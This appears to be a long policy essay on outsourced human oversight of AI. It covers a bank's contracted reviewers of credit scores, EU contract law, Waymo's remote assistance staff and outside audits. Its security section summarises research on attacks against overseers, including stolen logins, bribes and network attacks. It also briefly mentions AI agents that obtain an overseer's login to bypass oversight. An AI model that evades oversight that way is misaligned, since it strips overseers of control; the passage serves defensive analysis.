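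The power to stop the system is of little use if the bank can't lend without it. If a credit officer takes half an hour to decide an application unaided, a day's 12,000 applications would take 6,000 hours, or 750 officers working eight hours each. No bank keeps 750 people in reserve, so managers would be under pressure to leave a doubtful system running. A more realistic plan is to decide only the most urgent applications by hand and tell the other applicants to expect a delay. If one application in twenty were urgent, the bank would need 38 officers.

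The exit plan covers losing the contractor through bankruptcy, a dispute or poor work. Each option in the EBA draft has a practical difficulty. Another supplier may not have 125 reviewers, and would need time to train them. Taking the work back requires people who still know how to do it. Stopping the business means refusing or delaying loans. The bank could make the first two options easier by keeping seven reviewers of its own, who would check about 600 files a day. They would add less than 6 percent to the number of reviewers, and could train replacements, keep the bank's knowledge current and help test the contractor.

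### Checking the contractor with planted errors

Under the EBA draft, banks should be able to "control and challenge" the quality of a supplier's work, and a purely formal check that the supplier meets the rules is not enough. The draft leaves the method to the bank, which could, for example, plant files with known errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch.

The bank's own credit experts would prepare 200 files in which the score is wrong and agree on the right answer for each. They could invent the applicants or alter copies of old files. The bank would add ten of these files a day to the contractor's queue for 20 days, and make sure that no letters or loans were issued as a result.

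Say the reviewers catch 130 of the 200, a detection rate of 65 percent. Because 200 files are only a sample, luck affects the result. The usual formula for a 95 percent margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.066,

or 6.6 percentage points either way. The true rate for errors like these is therefore probably between 58 and 72 percent.

If 2 percent of the 12,000 daily scores are wrong, the system makes 240 errors a day. Reviewers who catch 65 percent of them miss 84, or between about 68 and 100 given the margin of error. If the bank tolerates at most 60 missed errors a day, the reviewers would have to catch 75 percent. That is above the margin of error for their catch rate, so the bank would have good reason to demand changes.

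A larger test would be more precise, but halving the margin takes four times as many planted files. If the contractor caught 70 percent in a second test of 200 files, the five-point improvement could easily be luck, because the margin on the difference is about nine points. The test is also too small to rank individual reviewers, who would see fewer than two planted files each on average.

The formula also assumes that the planted errors resemble the real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 108 of the 120 planted files with a misread income, but only 22 of the 80 in which the system has confused the applicant with somebody of the same name. The bank would measure a catch rate of 65 percent (130 of 200). If misread incomes make up 40 percent of real errors, rather than 60 percent as in the planted files, the same reviewers would catch only about 126 of the 240 daily errors and miss 114. The real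 catch rate would then be about 53 percent, well outside the margin of error. The bank can reduce this risk by copying errors that came to light through complaints and defaults, but it can't plant a type of error that nobody has discovered.

Reviewers may also behave differently during a test. If they recognise the planted files, or a manager at the contractor warns them, the result will be too high. The bank should therefore tell as few people as possible about the timing and make the files look ordinary. Adding all 200 on one day would nearly double the number of errors in the queue, and reviewers who keep finding errors may start to look harder.

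The test also has to include correct scores, because a reviewer who overrode everything would catch every planted error. On an ordinary day 11,760 scores are right. If reviewers wrongly overrode 2 percent of those, they would create 235 new errors while correcting 156, and the applicants as a group would be worse off than with no review. A contract that fined the contractor for each missed error, but not for needless overrides, would encourage reviewers to override too often.

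Finally, the estimate of 84 missed errors assumes that 2 percent of scores are wrong, which the bank can't check using the planted files. To estimate that rate, the bank's own reviewers could decide 600 randomly chosen applications without seeing the scores. If they found 12 errors, the true rate would probably lie between 1.2 and 3.5 percent. If the contractor catches 65 percent of errors, it could then be missing about 50 to 145 a day. The bank would need several days of such checks before it could rely on the figure of 84.

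### When the contractor knows more than the bank

Critics could object that the bank's retained responsibility is nominal. After five years, the contractor's staff would have handled nearly 22 million files, while the bank's board would have read 60 monthly reports, all written by the contractor. The board would be signing for work it could not judge. On this view, the law puts the blame on the bank and leaves the contractor with little to fear, even though the contractor knows more about the work.

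The bank can reply that it does not have to match the contractor's experience to check its work. Its experts need to know the right answer in 200 files for a planted-error test and decide 600 ordinary applications for the random check. Seven competent reviewers could do both. Keeping the bank responsible also gives it a reason to employ those seven people, because if liability passed to the contractor along with the work, the bank would save money by knowing as little as possible.

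This reply holds only for a bank that has kept some expertise. If its last experienced credit officer left three years ago, nobody there can write the test files, and the bank may have to ask the contractor to help test its own work. The ban on empty shells and the Medicare rule on compliance officers are both meant to prevent this, but they work only if a regulator checks who is employed and what they know. The reply is also weaker for errors that only the contractor can notice, such as a new kind of forged payslip that turns up at several of its clients.

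Under the Medicare rules, CMS can inspect the contractor's records directly instead of relying on what the insurer knows. It can also require an insurer to hire an independent auditor to check whether the insurer has corrected problems found in an earlier audit. Article 26 of the AI Act contains no comparable right to inspect an oversight contractor's records. It requires the bank to cooperate with the authorities, but if the contractor refuses to open its files, the bank can hand over only the records its contract entitles it to see.

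## What the contract with an oversight contractor has to say

The AI Act places its duties on providers, deployers and a few other parties, so the bank can demand little from its oversight contractor beyond what their contract requires. Other EU laws prescribe some of the contract's terms, but the bank has to write the rest, including almost all the terms that affect whether reviewers catch mistakes.

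### The terms EU law already requires

The AI Act's main rule on supply contracts is Article 25(4), which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces. The rule requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies AI models, tools, services, components or processes used in that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

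This rule covers the software company and its own suppliers, but not the oversight contractor, which supplies people to a deployer. The contractor would arguably be covered if the software company retrained its system on the reviewers' corrections, because the contractor would then be supplying a service used in the system. Even then, the agreement would be with the software company and would serve that company's compliance. The EU's AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms, but these too are for providers and their suppliers.

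Article 28 of the GDPR does apply to the contractor. Its reviewers read applicants' incomes and debts on the bank's behalf, which makes the contractor a processor, a firm that handles personal data for a controller (here, the bank). According to ISW Legal's *Article 28 — Processor*, their written contract must cover the subject matter and duration of the work, the bank's instructions, confidentiality, security and the use of further processors. *Article 28 processor* shows that the contractor must also allow audits and inspections, and must tell the bank immediately if it believes an instruction breaks data protection law. The bank can adopt ready-made terms from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021).

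A processor follows the controller's instructions and does not determine the purposes or essential means of the processing, as Thomas Helbing's *Processor (Article 28 GDPR)* explains. If the contractor set its own lending criteria or chose which data to collect, it might no longer be just a processor. Reviewers still need freedom to judge a file, so the safest arrangement is for the bank to write the criteria and the reviewers to decide how they apply to each applicant.

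These terms protect applicants' data, and a contract could meet all of them while allowing reviewers 20 seconds per file. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has more to do with the quality of the work. Its Article 30 lists terms for financial firms' contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. In *DORA030*, an answer published by the EU's insurance and pensions authority (EIOPA), the European Commission reads "ICT services" broadly, to include digital and data services provided through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. Each firm has to assess whether its own contracts are covered, and a contractor that only supplies reviewers probably falls under the banking guidelines instead.

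Article 30 is a useful checklist in either case. The official text on EUR-Lex requires every ICT contract to describe the service, set service levels, name the countries where the work takes place and give the bank rights to terminate. For critical or important functions, the contract must also set precise performance targets, require the provider to test contingency plans, and give the bank and its supervisors rights of inspection. The parties choose the targets. A promise that the review software will be available 99.9 percent of the time is a precise target, but it doesn't measure how many wrong scores the reviewers notice.

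### What the EU's model clauses leave blank

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a template for public bodies that buy AI systems. They are a working document and do not represent the Commission's official position. Private companies can adapt individual clauses, according to JD Supra's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*.

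The article on human oversight closely follows the design requirements in Article 14 of the AI Act. An optional paragraph requires the supplier to implement the measures described in Annex F before delivery. Annex F is a blank form with an instruction to describe the measures.

The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, considers this the template's most significant shortcoming. By design, the clauses contain no substantive requirements for how organisations develop or use AI. They also omit payment and liability, which the parties must settle in the main agreement. The drafters could have listed the questions that Annex F should answer, such as how long a review may take and who can stop the system, even though no single review time could suit both a loan decision and a medical scan.

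The template is also of limited use to the bank because it binds the company that sells the AI system. It has no terms on an outside firm's reviewers, their qualifications or their workload. The bank can borrow some of its optional terms for its contract with the software company, including real-time access to logs and help with explaining individual decisions. Another term lets the buyer copy the technical documentation for use within its own organisation. The bank's reviewers work for a different organisation, so the bank should add express permission to share the manual with them.

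### Reviewers' powers and workload

The scope clause lists the reviewers' tasks: check each score, correct it if necessary and report any pattern of errors. It also lists what they may not do, such as change the acceptable error rate, retrain the system or pass files to an AI tool that the bank has not approved. Without this clause, each company may assume that the other is looking for patterns of errors. The ban on retraining also protects the contractor, because under Article 25(1) a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties.

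The authority clause should make overrides take effect at once and forbid any ceiling on their number. Without it, reviewers may learn not to use their override button. If 240 of a day's 12,000 scores are wrong and a manager wants no more than 1 percent of scores overridden, even perfect reviewers would have to leave 120 errors uncorrected.

Escalation deadlines have to bind both companies. The contract could give a reviewer 10 minutes to report a suspected fault to the shift supervisor, who then has 20 minutes to reach the bank's duty officer. If the officer does not answer within 30 minutes, the supervisor may pause the system. The system would produce about 500 scores in the hour these steps could take. If only the contractor had a deadline, it could report the fault promptly and still have to let the system run all night.

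A minimum review time works best as a limit on workload. Without a limit, the contractor could cut its staff and still deliver every review on time. If reviewers had to spend five minutes on every file, they would sit idle over easy applications and have no extra time for difficult ones. A limit of 96 files per eight-hour shift gives them an average of at least five minutes per file and lets them spend more time where it is needed. The bank could also recheck a sample of the files closed in under a minute.

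The qualifications clause should require each reviewer to pass the bank's entrance test before handling real files. It should also require the contractor to report who has left and who has replaced them. Otherwise the contractor could win the work with experienced credit officers and gradually replace them with trainees. The bank would then fail in its duty to assign competent overseers, possibly without knowing it.

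### Explanations, records and audits

A reviewer who sees a low score and no reasons for it cannot easily tell that the system has misread a payslip. The contract should therefore entitle reviewers to see the main factors behind each score. Those explanations have to come from the software company, so the bank must first secure them in its contract with that company.

The software company may not have them either. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, which researchers wrote with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examines a hiring system that relies on another company's general-purpose model. The system's provider may struggle to get technical information from the model's developer, which may make the system harder for the deployer to oversee. The paper analyses an abstract system and does not measure how often this happens, but it gives the bank a reason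 to ask whether the software company has the agreement that Article 25(4) requires.

The contract should also guarantee the bank continuous access to the contractor's review records, so that when a planted-error test goes badly the bank can find out why.

Under the EU's model clauses, the buyer may audit the supplier once per calendar year, or when someone substantially modifies the system. That may suit software that seldom changes, but reviewers can slip into bad habits within weeks. The bank's audit clause should allow unannounced tests, visits to the contractor's offices, and interviews with reviewers without their managers present. It should give the bank's supervisors the same access. Without those rights, the bank and its supervisors would depend on what the contractor chose to show them.

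The European Commission's clauses also suggest a way to share the cost. The buyer pays its auditor and reimburses the supplier's reasonable expenses, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit reveals a breach. A dispute over the fee does not entitle the supplier to suspend its other obligations.

### Subcontractors, incidents and exit

If the contractor can subcontract freely, the reviewers the bank tested may not be the ones reading its files. The contract should require the bank's advance approval for each subcontractor and each new location. Every subcontractor should accept the same terms on workload, override powers and audits. The GDPR already requires the contractor to pass on its data protection duties, but it does not require the contractor to pass on the limit of 96 files a shift.

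The incident clause should set the same-day deadline for reporting suspected problems and forbid the contractor to wait for confirmation, because waiting could lead the bank to suspend the system too late. Under DORA, an ICT supplier must help with an incident related to its service either at no extra cost or at a price fixed beforehand, so that the parties don't have to negotiate a fee during the incident. The bank could also ask the contractor to warn it about new kinds of forged documents seen at other clients, without naming those clients.

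Exit terms matter most if the contractor fails or the relationship breaks down. Without them, the contractor could stop work and leave the bank with 12,000 unreviewed scores the next day. For important ICT services, DORA requires a transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the bank moves to another firm or takes the work back. The bank must also be able to end the contract if the arrangement prevents regulators from supervising the bank effectively.

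When the contract ends, the contractor should hand over its review records and training materials. The contract should also let the bank, or its next contractor, hire the reviewers. Outsourcing firms may ask for a ban on recruiting their staff, but the bank would then lose the people who know its files best.

### Securing the reviewers' access

A reviewer who can immediately override a score can also approve a loan that the bank should refuse. *Secure human oversight of AI*, led by researchers from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, explains why this power makes overseers a target. The paper treats oversight as an IT application and applies threat modelling, which examines a system from an attacker's point of view. It maps the flow of data between users, the AI system, overseers and managers, lists what needs protection, and matches possible attacks with defences.

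The things that need protection include the four conditions for effective oversight. An attacker who steals an overseer's login can direct what appear to be the overseer's actions, which takes away the overseer's self-control in the paper's sense. A bribe undermines fitting intentions. If overseers work in a different place from the AI system, an attack on their network can take away their causal power by preventing them from intervening. The paper also covers AI agents that obtain an overseer's login and bypass oversight altogether.

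All three attacks on people and networks are relevant to the bank. A fraudster whose application the system has refused needs only one dishonest reviewer to override the refusal. The 125 reviewers work for another company, so the bank does not control who joins, who leaves or how they connect. The contract should therefore require individual logins, encrypted connections and same-day removal of access when a reviewer leaves. Assigning files at random would make it harder for a bribed reviewer to find a particular application. The bank should store the record of overrides where reviewers cannot alter it, and should be able to pause the system without the contractor's help if the contractor's network fails.

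The paper also recommends training overseers to recognise manipulation and giving them a secure way to report bribes and threats. The analysis is theoretical, and the researchers call their list of defences a minimum. They do not estimate how likely each attack is, so the bank would have to decide which risks justify the most spending. Removing the reviewers' power to override would reduce the risk of fraud, but it would defeat the purpose of hiring them.

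### How payment changes the reviews

Suppose each reviewer costs the contractor €20 an hour. Five-minute reviews take 1,000 hours a day, so they cost the contractor €20,000 a day. The bank could pay €24,000 for that work at either €2 per file or €24 per hour. The contractor would make a profit of €4,000 a day under either contract, but it would have different ways to increase that profit.

| Basis of payment | How the contractor can earn more | Likely effect on reviews |
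|---|---|---|
| €2 per file | Cut reviews to one minute. Staff costs fall to €4,000 and daily profit rises to €20,000 | Reviewers miss more errors |
| €24 per hour | Stretch reviews to six minutes. The bank pays €28,800 and daily profit rises to €4,800 | Decisions take longer and cost more, with no guarantee of closer attention |
| Bonus for each error caught | Override every doubtful score | Reviewers catch more errors but also overturn more correct scores |

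Hourly payment is the safest of these for applicants, because the contractor gains nothing by rushing. But it gives the bank a reason to press for speed, so the workload limit should bind the bank as well. The contractor must also not pay its reviewers per file, since that would bring back the pressure to hurry.

Payment by detection rate looks attractive because it rewards the result that the bank wants. But the bank can measure that rate only with test files, and it also has to charge for needless overrides. Let *R* be the reward for correcting a wrong test score, *C* the charge for overturning a correct one, and *p* the chance that a particular score is wrong. Overriding pays on average when

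*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*R* + *C*).

If the reward is €30 and there is no charge, overriding pays whenever there is any chance of an error. With a charge of €10, it pays only when the chance of an error is above 25 percent, and with a charge of €30, only when it is above 50 percent. The bank can set the ratio of charge to reward by deciding how much worse it is to leave an error in place than to create one. As long as reviewers cannot recognise the test files, they have a reason to treat all files the same way.

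The best arrangement is probably hourly pay plus a small bonus of this kind. The bonus should be small because luck alone can change the result of a 200-file test by several percentage points, and because a large bonus would encourage managers to find out which files were tests. These predictions are based on arithmetic and assumptions about motives, so they show which behaviour each scheme rewards but not how strongly real reviewers would respond.

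### What an indemnity cannot do

An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. In the EU's model clauses, the supplier covers claims by third parties, including supervisory authorities, over breaches of intellectual property, data protection or equivalent rights. The bank also needs the contractor to cover losses from careless reviews. Otherwise, the bank could end up paying for the contractor's mistakes, and the contractor would have less reason to prevent them.

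The indemnity lets the bank recover money from the contractor but doesn't change the bank's duties under the AI Act. Under DORA, financial firms likewise remain "fully responsible" for their legal obligations when they use ICT suppliers. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refused gets nothing from the contractor's payment, but can still complain to the bank and may not know that the contractor exists.

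The promise is also worth only as much as the contractor can pay. Suppose reviewers overlook a fault for a year, and the bank wrongly refuses 22,000 people and pays each of them €500, or €11 million in total. A contractor that earns €24,000 a day from the bank receives less than €8.8 million a year and keeps about €1.5 million after paying its reviewers. Unless it has other income or insurance, the claim could bankrupt it, and the bank would lose both the money and its reviewers. The contract should therefore require insurance that covers this kind of loss.

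A very strict indemnity can also tempt the contractor's managers to keep quiet about its mistakes, because reporting one gives the bank evidence for a claim. The bank could reduce this temptation by capping the contractor's liability for mistakes it reports within a day and removing the cap for those it conceals.

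## Real-time oversight by remote staff: driverless cars

A driverless taxi that has stopped in traffic needs help within seconds, and the person who provides it may be on another continent and work for a contractor. The industry calls this work remote assistance, which means giving information or advice to a vehicle that drives itself. It differs from remote driving, in which a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates.

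Much of the public information about this work comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic US senator. In February 2026, he sent questions to seven companies, including Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet (Markey, 2026). His office published their answers in one file. It includes *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, in which Interiano (2026) answers for the driverless-truck company Aurora, and Waymo's answers, given by Ryan McNamara, its head of operations.

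### One request, step by step

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to do so. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what followed in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

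Nobody at Waymo was watching the car at that point. Waymo's remote staff do not follow a vehicle along its route, unlike the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. According to Waymo's letter, the driving software sends them a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could carry on safely alone. In Austin the request was "is this a school bus with active signals?"

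Waymo's system passes each request to an available agent certified for that type of task. Companies differ in what they let agents see. Zoox, another robotaxi company, gives its staff a tool that presents what the car's sensors detect, including sound, and what the software plans to do. Motional's staff can use the outside cameras and sensors but cannot see the cabin. Waymo's agents must be able to see some of the cabin, since their simpler tasks include checking whether a car is occupied or dirty.

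The agent can answer the question or, for harder requests, suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime. Waymo told Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. The software can also reject the advice. In one example from Waymo, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, who was assisting a car in Austin, answered "No". The car set off and passed the school bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The NTSB's preliminary account does not yet give a probable cause.

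*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites this incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, at least for questions of this kind. A car whose sensors detect a cyclist in its way can reject advice to proceed. But if the car consults a person because its software cannot tell whether a bus is signalling, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

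Remote assistance also misses any mistake the software makes with confidence, because the car doesn't ask for help. The bank's contractor would miss errors in the same way if it saw only the files that the scoring system had marked as doubtful. Somebody else has to look for the remaining errors. In Austin, the school district did much of that work by reporting repeated cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses. Waymo told the federal road safety regulator in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update, a month before the wrong answer from Michigan.

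### Delay and lost connections

Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.6 metres in that extra tenth of a second. If the agent then takes five seconds to study the scene and reply, the car travels another 78 metres. Most of the delay therefore comes from the time the agent needs to think, wherever they sit. The delay is also why remote staff can't prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo leaves emergency braking and swerving entirely to the car.

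Markey cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made remote driving worse. That finding matters for a company such as Tesla, whose staff can take direct control at low speed. It is weaker evidence about remote advice to a car that drives itself, and Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The greater risk from delay is that an agent approves a gap in traffic that has since closed. Waymo relies on its software to check the scene again before the car moves.

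If one of Waymo's centres stops working, its requests go to another. If a vehicle loses its connection to remote staff, a Waymo car is designed to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, an Aurora truck would leave the motorway, and Motional can send staff to the vehicle. Markey's office objects that these plans assume a car can reach a safe place without help.

Remote oversight also depends on enough staff being free to answer. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out, and Waymo cars stopped on the roads, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Suppose 700 cars sent a request at the same moment and 70 agents took 30 seconds over each. The last car would wait five minutes, possibly while blocking an ambulance. A company that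 staffs for average demand will have too few agents when this happens.

### What Waymo disclosed about its staff

At a Senate hearing on 4 February, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some remote agents worked in the Philippines. Asked how many, he replied, "I just don't have that number", TheBlaze reported. Waymo stated in its letter two weeks later that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, about half of them in the Philippines. The table compares Waymo's arrangements with those of three other companies that answered Markey.

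| Company | Where remote staff work | Who employs or manages them | Can they move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Outside vendors manage the Philippine staff, under Waymo's supervision | An agent can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Waymo had used this only in training |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
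| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Aurora | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | May Mobility | No |

Waymo keeps the most difficult work in the US. Its Event Response Team deals with collisions, the police and towing. After a Waymo car struck a student, who reported minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

The agents in the Philippines must hold a driving licence valid there, speak English at an upper-intermediate level, and pass drug tests. Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars drive. All agents practise on recordings of real events and handle live requests under supervision. They must pass a test for each type of request, and they retrain every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification at once and has to take remedial training. Waymo measures both correctness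 and handling time, so agents have reason to be both careful and quick.

Waymo refused to give its official ratio of staff to vehicles, which it treats as a trade secret. Its *Advice, not control* (2026), published on the same day as the letter, put the fleet at 3,000 vehicles. With 70 agents on duty, that makes one agent for every 43 cars. This ratio is rough because some cars are parked at any given time and agents are not assigned to particular cars. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or nearly 300 people working 40 hours each.

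In 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 1.5 workers per car, who stepped in every few kilometres, according to the *New York Times*, cited in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026). Waymo's 300 people would be one worker for every ten cars. The two figures may not count the same jobs, and General Motors has since closed the Cruise service, so the comparison shows at most how much staffing can differ between companies.

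### Markey's objections and Waymo's replies

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because the car resolves most of them itself, and that competitors could learn from the data. The staffing figures give only a rough upper limit on how often the cars request help. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, or 340 miles for each hour that an agent is on duty. An agent who took 30 seconds per request could handle 120 an hour, enough for one request every three miles, but the true rate could be close to that or a hundred times lower.

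Waymo is right that a count of requests would be a poor measure of safety. It would be more useful to know what share of the agents' answers changed what the car did, and what share of those answers were wrong. Waymo already samples its agents' work to check quality, so it could estimate the second figure without publishing how its software works.

Markey's second complaint concerns licences. The test for a Philippine licence does not cover American road rules, and his office found that Waymo was the only one of the seven with a substantial share of staff who had no US licence. Waymo answers that these agents never drive the cars and that it teaches them the local rules. The Austin mistake involved a local traffic rule, but the agent who made it was in Michigan, so moving every job to the US would not have prevented it. Waymo could learn more about its agents by planting test questions about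 school buses, as the bank does with loan files.

The security objection is harder to dismiss. Markey warned that hostile groups could seize an overseas centre and gain driver-like control of thousands of vehicles, and that its staff might be subject to foreign law. Waymo replied that its agents cannot steer, that the software can reject unsafe advice, and that it encrypts connections and restricts each account to certified tasks. These measures make it unlikely that an intruder could drive a car into a crowd, but they would do less to stop one from giving hundreds of cars plausible but wrong answers, as the Austin case suggests. That risk also exists at a centre in Arizona.

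Markey also complained that no law explicitly required remote staff to be sober. Waymo told him that it tests 45 percent of its agents at random every three months. This may be stricter than a legal minimum would be, but Waymo is free to change its policy.

### Regulating the person, the firm or the vehicle maker

Germany regulates the person who oversees a driverless vehicle. Under 2021 amendments to its Road Traffic Act, such a vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The vehicle's keeper must make sure that someone carries out this role. A 2022 ordinance, as adopted, required the supervisor to have a driving licence and either an engineering degree or a technician's qualification in a relevant field.

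The German rule prevents a company from giving the work to untrained staff. But people can recognise a school bus without an engineering degree, and an employer can still assign too many vehicles to someone who has one. The rule is better suited to supervisors who have to judge whether the driving system itself is faulty than to agents who answer simple questions all day.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for firms to be licensed as operators of "no-user-in-charge" journeys, in which nobody on board is responsible for the driving. The licensed operator takes general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. An operator that hired a contractor's staff to do this would still hold the licence and answer to the regulator. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations, and in 2025 the government was planning to bring the full system into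 force in the second half of 2027.

The US has no federal standard for remote assistance, so the rules vary by state. California, where Waymo carried more than a million passengers a month in 2025, requires the manufacturer to hold a permit. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted licensing and training standards for both remote drivers and remote assistants, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) explains that robotaxi companies must also meet the Public Utilities Commission's requirements, which the new rules do not change.

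Under a further Californian law, whether remote staff must be in the US depends on whether their work counts as driving. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) requires remote drivers to be in the US and to hold a licence valid in California. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. An earlier version, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, applied the same requirements to remote assistants, which would have ended Waymo's use of Philippine staff for Californian cars. The final law leaves out remote assistants. Its opening findings still declare that people "providing remote input" must be in the US, but the binding section covers only those who brake, steer, accelerate or change gear in real time.

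The legislature also dropped a staffing ratio. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticised a draft that required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles and treated drivers and assistants alike. With all 3,000 of its cars on the road, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty under that ratio, 14 times as many as it had. The final law requires enough staff to respond immediately to every request for support, except when wider network failures cut the cars off. Because a fixed ratio does not adjust for how often cars need help, the final rule is better if regulators test it under conditions like the San Francisco power cut.

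Florida also requires remote operators to be in the US. Markey called it the only state with this requirement, but his source was a 2020 paper.

Federal proposals could change all of this. When Senator Edward J. Markey published his findings on 31 March, his office announced that he was working on a bill to set standards for the location, qualifications and response delays of remote staff (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February, would override state laws on autonomous vehicles. Congress might fold the act into a larger highway bill, Gallagher reported in *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*. In July, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described a separate proposal to keep robotaxis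 from blocking emergency crews. If Congress overrode the state rules without setting its own standard for remote staff, only the companies' own policies would govern their work.

### What a licence adds to a contract

Normally only Waymo and its vendor in the Philippines could enforce the contract between them, even if it contained every requirement in California law and many more. The children in Austin are not parties to it, and if both companies are content with fast, cheap answers, neither has a reason to complain about a careless one. A licensing authority can act without either company's consent.

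A regulator that issues permits can also demand information. The companies could refuse to answer Markey's questions without legal penalty, but a company that withholds data required by its permit risks losing the permit. From July 2028, SB 1246 will require manufacturers to report every quarter on crashes, immobilised cars and how quickly their technicians reach the scene, and the DMV will publish summaries. The reports need not include how often cars request remote assistance, which is the figure Markey wanted, so companies could keep it secret even in California.

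A regulator can also stop a company from operating, as the DMV did with Cruise. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person about 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Two months earlier, when Cruise cars were blocking emergency crews, the DMV had negotiated a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet, because its only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke the permit. The April 2026 rules let it restrict a company's fleet size, hours or area instead. Regulators are more likely to penalize a moderate failure if they can do so without closing the company.

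But a licence covers only the firm that holds it. In California the manufacturer holds the permit, and the vendor that supplies its remote agents doesn't need one. Similarly, the bank holds a banking licence, but the firm that supplies its 125 reviewers needs none for that work. If a regulator licensed oversight contractors directly, it could test their staff once on behalf of all their clients. Those clients might then treat the licence as proof of quality and stop doing their own tests.

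California has come close to this for one group of workers. SB 1246 requires the technicians who go to a stranded car to work for the manufacturer or for a contractor that meets certain conditions, such as employing at least 50 such technicians. The law sets no such conditions for contractors that supply remote assistants.

Regulators have the most difficulty investigating workers abroad. If an agent in the Philippines gave a wrong answer and a car injured a child, California could restrict Waymo's permit, but its officials would have no authority to enter the vendor's office or make the agent testify. They would depend on Waymo for the recording, which is risky, as the dispute over Cruise's video shows. To reduce the problem, the state could require Waymo, as a condition of its permit, to keep a complete record of each request in the US, make agents available for interview, and secure the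 regulator's right to inspect the vendor, much as Medicare insurers must do with their contractors. If the vendor then refused to cooperate, Waymo would have to replace it or risk losing its permit.

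## Outside auditors: what they check and what audits have achieved

California could also require Waymo to hire an auditor to inspect its vendor in the Philippines. New York City and the European Union already make some companies commission outside audits. The New York law covers AI hiring tools, and employers have had to publish the results since July 2023, so researchers have been able to count the employers that complied and check how much the audits reveal.

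### How an audit runs

The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI systems still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors that the companies select. Many assessors are small organisations that could come to depend on money from the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. The bank's audit firm could likewise fear losing next year's contract if its report is harsh.

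*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, rules out any payment that depends on the findings. This removes the most direct incentive to skew them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that the rules cannot remove another incentive, an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

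The company and the auditor then agree on the scope. The bank could commission an audit of the scoring software alone, or one that also covers the reviewers, their records and the procedure for stopping the system. The narrow audit would be cheaper, but it would miss a night shift that spends 40 seconds on each file. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a toolkit for the broader audit. The assessor draws up a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life and interviews the people responsible. The assessor then grades both the process and its results against a rubric and writes a report recommending improvements. At the bank, an interview might reveal that the duty officer doesn't know how to pause the system.

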